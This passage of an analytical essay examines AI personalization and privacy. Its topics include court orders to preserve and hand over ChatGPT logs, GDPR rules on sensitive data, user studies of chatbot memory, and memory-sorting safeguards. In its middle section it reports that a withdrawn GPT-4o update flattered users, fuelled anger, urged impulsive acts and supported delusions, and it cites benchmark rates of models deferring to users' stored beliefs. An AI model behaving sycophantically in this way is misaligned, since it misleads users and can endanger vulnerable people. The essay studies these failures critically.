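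After the plaintiffs renewed their request in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on May 13 to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. She noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep this data without an order, and that the number of deleted conversations appeared significant, based on the plaintiffs' letter.

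Under its ordinary terms, OpenAI removes a deleted chat from the user's account at once and from its own systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat for legal or security reasons. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order affected people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and developers without an agreement that OpenAI would retain nothing. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers. The nurse's deletions would have worked as usual if she had used ChatGPT through an Enterprise account at her hospital, but not on her own account.

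OpenAI began preserving deleted and temporary chats in mid-May but did not tell users until June 5, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Anyone who deleted a chat during those three weeks probably assumed it would be gone within a month.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement the court approved on October 9. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, report that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. The agreement excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and required OpenAI to keep preserving data from selected accounts. On October 22, OpenAI said it still held some data from April to September 2025, that only a small legal and security team could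 open it, and that it would not give the data to anyone "at this time".

### Orders to hand over conversations

The court also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs conversations from the tens of billions it had kept in the ordinary course of business. The plaintiffs first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million with personal details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI offered instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

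Judge Wang ordered the full sample on November 7, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the judges accepted that users had a real interest in privacy but found it sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the parties could use the logs. Even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles counted as relevant, because they could help OpenAI argue that its use of the articles was fair. Judge Stein also distinguished the logs from secret wiretaps because users had given their data to OpenAI voluntarily.

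OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called the November order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever" ordered by a federal district court, though OpenAI had an interest in saying so. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that on March 9, 2026, Judge Wang ordered the company to hand over another 88 million anonymous conversations.

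A sample of 20 million conversations is a tiny share of the total, but a frequent user could easily have one in it because the chance adds up over many conversations. Suppose that OpenAI held 20 billion conversations (an invented figure) and chose the sample at random. Each conversation would have a 0.1% chance of being included, so someone with 100 conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample, and someone with 1,000 about 63%. Appearing in the sample doesn't mean that anyone would read the conversation or identify its author, but removing names offers less protection when the conversation itself is distinctive. If the nurse had described her diabetes, her night shifts and the size of her hospital in one chat, a colleague could probably recognize her.

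In July 2026, the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding its ability to search them, and asked the court to punish the company, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denied violating a preservation order. The wider case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling on November 2, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

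### What remains of the user's control

The argument for allowing personalization to circumstances relies on users being able to delete what they have shared. Deletion can mean that the assistant stops using a fact or that the company no longer has it. Under the preservation order, users could still stop the assistant from using a fact, because OpenAI stored the deleted chats separately and could not use them for other purposes. If the nurse had deleted a chat about her blood sugar, the stored copy would not have influenced the assistant's later answers to her, but for a time she could not have made OpenAI erase it.

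The order was temporary, OpenAI restricted access to the data, and a court could also demand records from a doctor or a bank. These are good reasons not to conclude that deletion has generally failed. But the user's control still depends on litigation in which the user has no part, as it did for the nurse, who did not sue OpenAI and whom neither side represented.

None of this supports a looser rule for circumstances than for values. The order covered every deleted log, whether the user had written about diabetes or vaccine mandates. But it treated people differently by account type, and the later agreement added exceptions by country. The European exception suggests that data protection law can strengthen a user's control where a company's deletion policy cannot.

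### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The company says the model flattered users, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

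OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

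A simplified version of the training reward shows how this could happen. Let r_main(x, y) be the main score for answer y to prompt x, let r_thumbs(x, y) be a score learned from the ratings, and let w be the weight on the ratings. The total is

R(x, y) = (1 − w) · r_main(x, y) + w · r_thumbs(x, y).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.5 on the ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w = 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If w = 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The answers and the users' tastes are the same in both cases, but in the second the developer has given more weight to a signal that favors agreement.

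This formula has no variable for the individual user. OpenAI combined ratings from many people to train one model, which it then gave to everyone. OpenAI first described the problem as one of ChatGPT's default personality. It did not fit the product to each person's politics or religion, so a rule against personalizing to values would have left the thumbs-up reward in place.

The role of memory is less clear. In its May account, OpenAI said that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, "although we don’t have evidence that it broadly increases it". This fits experiments by Jain and colleagues in which memory profiles made some models much more agreeable but had no significant effect on others. Memory could still have contributed to the problem, since OpenAI had included memory-related changes in the update and published no test that separated their effect from that of the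 ratings.

OpenAI's checks failed partly because they relied on similar signals. In small-scale tests, users seemed to like the new model, and automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and decided to release the model. If people tend to prefer agreeable answers, testing whether they like a model will not reveal that it agrees too much. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release, even when users' ratings look good.

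OpenAI also proposed more personalization as part of the remedy, including a choice of default personalities and easier ways for users to shape the model's behavior. It argued that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. These options might help someone who wants blunt answers, but someone who likes flattery could choose more of it. Learning a separate reward for each user from the same thumbs-up ratings could even reproduce the problem for each of them. The withdrawn update shows that a model can be sycophantic without being personalized to users' values, but that isn't evidence that such personalization would be safe.

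### What users want and what they get

Products can also personalize in ways that their users don't want. *Personalization in Practice*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, compared the personalization people want with the personalization they get, using two studies from April and May 2025. The first surveyed 1,200 people in the United States about which of 60 questions they would want a chatbot to personalize its answers to. In the second, another 800 people asked a chatbot 13 standard questions from their own accounts, half on ChatGPT and half on Gemini, and sent back the answers. Each study recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

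How many people wanted personalization depended on the topic. In the survey, 66% wanted it for a question about what to make for dinner and 63% for one about discussing strengths and weaknesses in an interview, but only 21% for questions about Python code. Across subjects, the share ranged from 30% for technology to 57% for travel, with health at 41%. Participants also wrote instructions for a chatbot, many of which were too vague to follow. In these instructions, 22% asked it not to personalize work topics, while 9% wanted personalization only for work.

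These answers are mostly about circumstances and tastes. The survey's eleven subject areas do not include politics or religion, so the results can't show whether the nurse would want an answer about mandates to reflect her views.

For seven questions, the researchers compared what people wanted with what they got. They measured personalization as

1 − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5,

where s₁ to s₅ are the shares of users who received each of the five most common recommendations. If everyone gets the same five movies, the result is 0. If each of the five goes to only a tenth of users, it is 0.9. By this measure, the chatbots personalized more than people wanted on five questions, including movies, and less than they wanted on cuisines and dating apps.

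The comparison is rough. Chatbots can vary their answers at random, and the formula counts this variation as personalization. The survey figure is a share of people, while the other is a share of recommendations, so the two could differ even in an ideal product.

The individual examples are more convincing. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian food to only four. It recommended an app for queer people to 14 of 77 queer users. It recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. A product can therefore have personal information about people and still give them answers that fit badly.

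### Memories that users did not know about

Of the 400 ChatGPT users in the field study, 238 had saved memories, and 55% of those had not known the feature existed, so they could not have inspected or deleted what it saved. Gemini at that time personalized from search history instead, and 67% of its users did not know this. Some products save details without a request from the user, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that Meta AI does this.

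The saved memories that participants shared included detailed health histories, illicit drug use, and information about friends and their children. After looking at their own saved memories, 23% of users said they wanted to remove something for privacy reasons and 36% said they might.

Asking the chatbot what information it had about a user was not a reliable alternative. Among ChatGPT users who had put their name in the custom instructions, 39% got a reply saying it did not have their name. Among those who had not, 24% got a name anyway, and it was wrong in 15 of 36 cases. One participant reported that everything in the saved memories was false, including the name, age and job.

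Wang and colleagues also tested whether a small payment would persuade people to share their saved memories. They offered a randomly chosen half of the participants an extra $0.40. Among participants with saved memories, 44% of those offered the payment shared them, compared with 21% of the others. The researchers call this a "privacy paradox", because people say they value privacy but give up sensitive data for very little. The result shows that consent can depend on a trivial incentive, but more than half of the people offered money still refused. The recipients were also researchers who had promised not to publish identifying information, so the result doesn't show what people would accept from an advertiser or an employer.

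Opinions of the feature also seemed to change during the study. After seeing their stored memories, 91% of ChatGPT users said they would use memory in future, but by the end only 26% chose to keep personalization on. Part of this drop may come from the wording of the later question, which asked whether people wanted instructions for turning personalization off and could have suggested that doing so was sensible.

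### Stereotypes in practice and in tests

Black participants worried more than White participants, and women more than men, about receiving stereotyped answers and about receiving generic ones. Wang and colleagues call this a "double bind", because a user may get answers designed for a typical user unlike them if they turn personalization off, or answers based on assumptions about their race or gender if they turn it on.

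The answers differed less between groups than these worries might suggest, and most of the differences the researchers tested were not statistically significant. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, which many people would want. Gemini also gave them different credit card and neighborhood suggestions, and there was preliminary evidence that the cards it recommended to women had lower fees and the neighborhoods lower incomes. These suggestions do not depend on anyone's moral or political values. If a chatbot steers the nurse toward a cheaper neighborhood because she is a woman, the harm comes from using a fact about her to guess what she can afford.

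The study also gives a reason to be cautious about laboratory tests. When simulated Black users told GPT-4o mini "Keep in mind that I am Black", it recommended *Black Panther* to all of them, compared with 6% of simulated White users. In the field study, it recommended the film to one of 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black. Stating a user's identity outright in the prompt can greatly exaggerate what happens in a product, where that fact may be absent or just one of many.

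This weakens tests such as the one by Vijjini and colleagues, which stated a user's identity in a single sentence. It matters less for tests that supply detailed memories, but those also use invented people and often include the relevant fact by design. The field study is limited to the United States and to products from the spring of 2025.

### What incident records can establish

News reports, complaints and companies' accounts of failures describe harms that tests may have missed, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that a harm can happen. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes people reporting that GPT-4o was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Their reports showed that the fault had reached the public despite OpenAI's checks.

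It takes more than a collection of cases to estimate how often it happens. If people have N conversations, a fraction p of them cause harm, and someone reports a fraction q of the harmful ones, the expected number of reports is

N · p · q.

A hundred reports could reflect 1,000 harmful conversations if people report one in ten, or 100,000 if they report one in a thousand. A rise in reports could also come from more users or more press attention, with no change in the product.

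The same problem affects comparisons between the two kinds of personalization. If an assistant tells the nurse's landlord about her diabetes, she may find out when the landlord mentions it, and she can then complain. If it slants an explanation of mandates toward her views, she may just think it gave a good answer. Suppose each happens 1,000 times, and people report one in 10 disclosures but only one in 200 slanted answers. The records would contain 100 disclosures and five slanted answers, although the two were equally common. Harms from personalizing to circumstances can also go unnoticed, for example when an assistant leaves out a job suggestion because of someone's health.

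It is also hard to tell from a single conversation why a model replied as it did. A reply that encourages someone to cut off a relative might result from a remembered quarrel or religious belief, the wording of the question, or the model's tendency to agree with everyone. To separate these causes, an investigator would need the exact model and the saved text it received, and would have to repeat the request many times with each part removed in turn. Usually only the company could do this, because a screenshot of the conversation does not show the memories the product supplied.

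## Laws and safeguards: restricting kinds of information or restricting uses

A rule that allowed personalization to a user's circumstances but limited personalization to their values would restrict a kind of information. A rule can instead restrict uses by limiting what a company or model does with information, whatever it is about. European data protection law contains both kinds of restriction, but neither separates circumstances from values.

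### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to the nurse's night shifts as well as to her diabetes and her view of mandates. Three of its requirements matter most for an assistant with memory:

- *Purpose limitation*: a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways that are incompatible with them.
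- *Storage limitation*: it may keep data that identifies a person only for as long as those purposes require.
- *Erasure*: people can require a company to delete their data in certain situations, for example when they withdraw their consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. The company may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim.

The law therefore restricts how companies use information about a user's circumstances. A company that remembers the nurse's shifts to suggest mealtimes can't simply pass her schedule to an insurer. How much this protects her depends on how precisely the company has to describe its purposes, because almost any use within the assistant would fit a purpose as broad as "personalizing your experience".

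Article 9 of the regulation, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, sets a stricter rule for some information. It prohibits companies from processing data about health or data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. The exceptions include explicit consent for one or more specified purposes.

Both kinds of personalization use information on each side of this line. The nurse's diabetes and her opposition to mandates fall under the stricter rule, while her shifts and income fall under the ordinary one. Unlike the common view, the law treats her values as a privacy matter. She can consent to the use of information about both her diabetes and her opposition to mandates, but not her sister's miscarriage, because explicit consent has to come from the person the data describes.

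Article 9 does little about echo chambers. Once the nurse explicitly agrees to let an assistant use her political opinions to personalize its answers, the article does not require those answers to be balanced. The regulation's general duty to process data fairly might cover an extreme case, but it was not designed to settle how much weight an answer should give to bodily autonomy.

### Information that reveals something else

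A rule about sensitive information also has to cover facts that suggest it. The EU Court of Justice considered this problem in a Lithuanian case, C-184/20, described in Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. A national law required people who received public funds to declare their interests. These declarations appeared online and included information about a spouse or partner. On August 1, 2022, the court ruled on a challenge by someone who had faced a penalty for not filing a declaration.

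A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) therefore held that publishing the name counted as processing special category data (Van Bael & Bellis, *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*). According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the same reading applies to data that indirectly reveals someone's health, beliefs or political views.

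On this reading, a company could not avoid Article 9 by deleting "is Jewish" while keeping a record of kosher meals. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that removing the name of a sensitive attribute from memory hardly reduced what messages revealed. The Lithuanian case concerned publication to anyone with an internet connection, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a company that privately stores facts from which it could infer a belief but never does.

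The broad reading also creates a practical problem, because a large share of an ordinary chat history might count as revealing political opinions. Lee and colleagues could often infer people's political party from their comments in non-political forums. If nearly every memory is sensitive, developers can't use the category to decide which memories need special care, and they have to look at how the assistant uses them.

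California's Consumer Privacy Act divides the same information differently, listing health information and religious or philosophical beliefs as sensitive, but not political opinions. The nurse's belief about medical decisions might therefore qualify even though her position on a mandate bill would not. The act lets businesses process sensitive data without consent, but consumers can limit them to certain uses, such as providing the service they asked for. This right applies only if the business uses the data to infer characteristics about them. The rule therefore largely restricts how data is used. It would probably do little about an assistant that slants its answers, since the nurse asked for a personalized service.

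### Changes to EU law in 2026

The EU has started to loosen its rules for AI developers, again without separating circumstances from values. One change is already law. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act that allow companies to process personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus* explains that the European Commission's original proposal covered special category data and required developers to show that other data would not be enough, protect the sensitive data, and delete it afterwards.

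Such a permission could help developers detect harms that users can't see. A developer could use health data to check whether an assistant steers people with diabetes away from consulting work, or data about beliefs to check whether it refuses more requests from members of one religion. The law would allow both uses for the same reason.

A larger change, still only a proposal, would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data used in developing and operating AI systems. According to *The Digital Omnibus* (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026), the Commission is concerned that having only ten exceptions may hinder companies that train models on large datasets from many sources. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the new exception on October 21, 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting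 rules* notes that the Council added safeguards to the exception and kept the current definition of personal data.

The Council's text has also drawn criticism for weakening purpose limitation. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that noyb, a privacy group, objects to an article that would presume companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. The activist Max Schrems says this would permit processing because of the technology used, whatever the purpose of the processing. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes a narrower change. Companies could train AI on personal data without consent when this served their legitimate interest, but the GDPR's existing legal basis and right to object would still apply.

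An earlier draft left out such an article. The Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), explains that several governments wanted the GDPR to stay technology-neutral. If noyb's reading of the October text is right, the nurse would lose some control over data about her shifts and income, and over everything else she has typed. Using data about her diabetes and beliefs would still require a separate exception under Article 9. None of this is settled, because negotiations can't begin until the Parliament agrees its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

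### Three tiers of limits on answers

Kirk and colleagues propose a framework for deciding who may set the limits of personalization. It has three tiers:

- *Immutable restrictions* cover answers that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. The company that provides the model must enforce them.
- *Optional restrictions and requirements* reflect the values of the company that provides the model or of the organization that builds an application on it.
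- *Tailored requirements* are the user's own preferences, which apply within the limits of the other two tiers.

A hospital that offered its staff an assistant could use the middle tier to stop it from discussing mandates or to make it present both sides. If neither the hospital nor the model's provider set such a rule, the nurse could ask for answers that start from bodily autonomy. Kirk and colleagues would let models express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values. Those limits would exclude fascism but not opposition to mandates.

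All three tiers concern types of answer, not the facts a model holds. This can be written as a choice of the best answer for user u from a restricted set:

y* = argmax R(x, y, u), where y ∈ A₁ ∩ A₂.

Here R(x, y, u) scores answer y to prompt x for user u, A₁ is the set of answers the law permits, and A₂ is the set the providers permit. The nurse's circumstances and values can both affect the score, but not which answers are available, because A₁ and A₂ are the same for everyone.

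A shared set of permitted answers, A₂, misses dangers that depend on the person. For example, it might allow a list of cheap meals high in sugar for someone with diabetes. Providers could replace A₂ with a set for each user, A₂(u), that may be smaller than A₂ but never larger, so that personal facts could make an assistant more careful but not less.

Restrictions on types of answer are also poorly suited to protecting privacy, because whether a message may contain her glucose readings depends on who receives it. None of the tiers limits how long a company may keep the readings.

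Kirk and colleagues acknowledge problems with enforcement. They don't give principles for deciding which restrictions belong in which tier, and a system that adapts to each user's feedback is hard to audit. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can also remove the limits from an openly released model. The framework works best for large commercial assistants, whose providers must answer to regulators and want to protect their reputations.

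### Sorting memories by domain

Developers can also restrict the use of information by task, so that a fact about one part of a user's life affects only the answers it is relevant to. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this on seven models in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. Products often give a model its memories as one unsorted list. The researchers had another model sort the memories under eleven headings, such as health, employment, finance and housing, before giving them all to the model being tested.

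In a second version, the sorting model could add its own headings, such as "family". A third divided each heading into subheadings. The method relies on the headings to indicate which memories belong together. No version removed any memories, so a model answering a question about housing could still read the user's diagnosis under "health".

The researchers measured the effect with PersistBench, a benchmark of cases found by searching for ones that make models fail. They also tried a filter that gave the model only memories close enough in meaning to the question. The table shows average failure rates.

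| Arrangement of memories | Leakage between domains | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Eleven fixed headings | about 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Headings the sorting model can add to | about 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Filter by similarity | 24.4% | 71.3% |

The leakage rates for the two sets of headings are calculated from the paper's average reductions, 5.7% and 8.8%. The results for individual models show that these are percentage points. For example, leakage in DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 69.0% to 55.0% with flexible headings. Subheadings helped less, reducing leakage by an average of 4.2 points.

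Sorting prevented at most about a sixth of the leakage and did not clearly reduce useful recall. The apparent 2.6-point improvement in recall is small, about 18 of 700 cases across the seven models. Combining headings with instructions on how to use memories reduced leakage slightly further. The filter prevented more than half of the leakage, but it made the assistant fail to use helpful memories in most cases, which defeats much of the purpose of having a memory.

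Adding headings hardly changed sycophancy. Models deferred to the user's stored beliefs in 96.5% of cases with an unsorted list and about 95% with headings. None of the eleven headings is for political, moral or religious beliefs, but adding one would probably not solve the problem, because a heading does not specify whether the model should treat a belief as a preference to respect or as a fact.

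Hannoon and colleagues found that sorting works best when a memory clearly belongs to one domain. The nurse's diabetes belongs under health, but it also affects when she eats, which shifts she can work and what she needs in a hotel room. The test may also understate how hard sorting is, because each case had at most 16 memories, while a product may accumulate hundreds. A stricter design would hide every domain except the one the task needs, but it would withhold relevant facts whenever it missed a connection between domains.

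### Four policies for one nurse

The rules and safeguards described so far suggest four policies. They would lead to different answers to the nurse's requests, assuming she has not given any special consent:

| Policy | When should I eat? | Message to her landlord | Should hospitals require vaccination? | What dose of insulin is lethal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow circumstances, limit values | Fits her shifts and diabetes | May mention her diabetes | Same balance as for anyone | Her job may excuse the request |
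| Limit both by sensitivity | Fits her shifts only | Has no stored diagnosis to mention | Same balance as for anyone | Her job may excuse the request |
| Allow both, restrict use by task | Fits her shifts and diabetes | Omits her diabetes if the sorting works | May lean toward her view | Her job may excuse the request |
| Allow both within fixed safety rules | Fits her shifts and diabetes | May mention her diabetes | Starts from her priorities, with accurate facts | Same limits as for anyone |

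*Allowing circumstances and limiting values* prevents an assistant from deliberately adapting its moral and political answers to the nurse's commitments. It does not address disclosed diagnoses, job suggestions that leave out consulting, or an assistant that takes her side in a quarrel. It also fails if the model infers her politics from the circumstances it is allowed to use. The nurse loses recommendations that take her priorities seriously and corrections that address her own reasons for believing a rumor. Gârbacea's proposal comes closest to this policy, though it would restrict some circumstances too.

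*Limiting both by sensitivity* best protects intimate facts from exposure, because a company can't lose or hand over what it never stored. But it doesn't prevent harms that come from ordinary facts. The memories that weakened refusals in PS-Bench were about things like hobbies and work, and few would count as sensitive. It most disadvantages people who are ill or in distress, since a user's mental health was the most useful single fact in the PENGUIN tests. Explicit consent reduces this disadvantage for users who know the choice exists, but many ChatGPT users with saved memories had not known about the feature.

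Article 9 follows this approach, and the Future of Privacy Forum supports a version of it. The Forum suggests different default settings for a chat about mental health and one about restaurants, along with some fixed limits, such as never sharing a user's sexual orientation with third parties. It also recommends testing whether a model attributes a religion or political views to users, and whether an assistant has erased a deleted memory or is only temporarily suppressing it. Processing sensitive data on the user's device could reduce the conflict between privacy and usefulness, although the Forum notes that this may not work for complex tasks.

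*Restricting use by task* aims to keep facts about the nurse out of tasks where they don't belong, while still letting the assistant use detailed information about her. It is the policy closest to Nissenbaum's account of privacy and to purpose limitation. Hannoon and colleagues' headings, privacy prompts, and training against disclosure are all attempts to carry it out. The policy is weak when the information is relevant to the task, as her belief is to a question about mandates or her job is to one about insulin. She also loses some privacy because the company still stores everything, and the assistant is less useful whenever the system wrongly withholds a fact.

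*Fixed safety rules* deal with the insulin question directly, since neither the nurse's job nor her beliefs could loosen them. The reminder that Guo and colleagues added before an assistant used its memories works in a similar way. Kirk and colleagues favor such rules, and so do Guan and colleagues. But rules about danger and accuracy do not limit what a company stores, and an assistant that follows them can still entrench an opinion by presenting only the true facts that support it. Requiring the assistant to include the best opposing case would help with the second problem. Under these rules, the nurse would sometimes get a longer answer than she wanted, and she would get no more help than a stranger when she had a professional reason to ask a risky question.

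Outsiders can check a rule about an assistant's answers more easily than a rule about what information it stores. To test a rule about answers, a researcher can create accounts with different memories, ask the same question from each, and compare the results. Checking a rule about stored information requires access to the company's systems, because an assistant that never mentions a user's diabetes may still have it on record.
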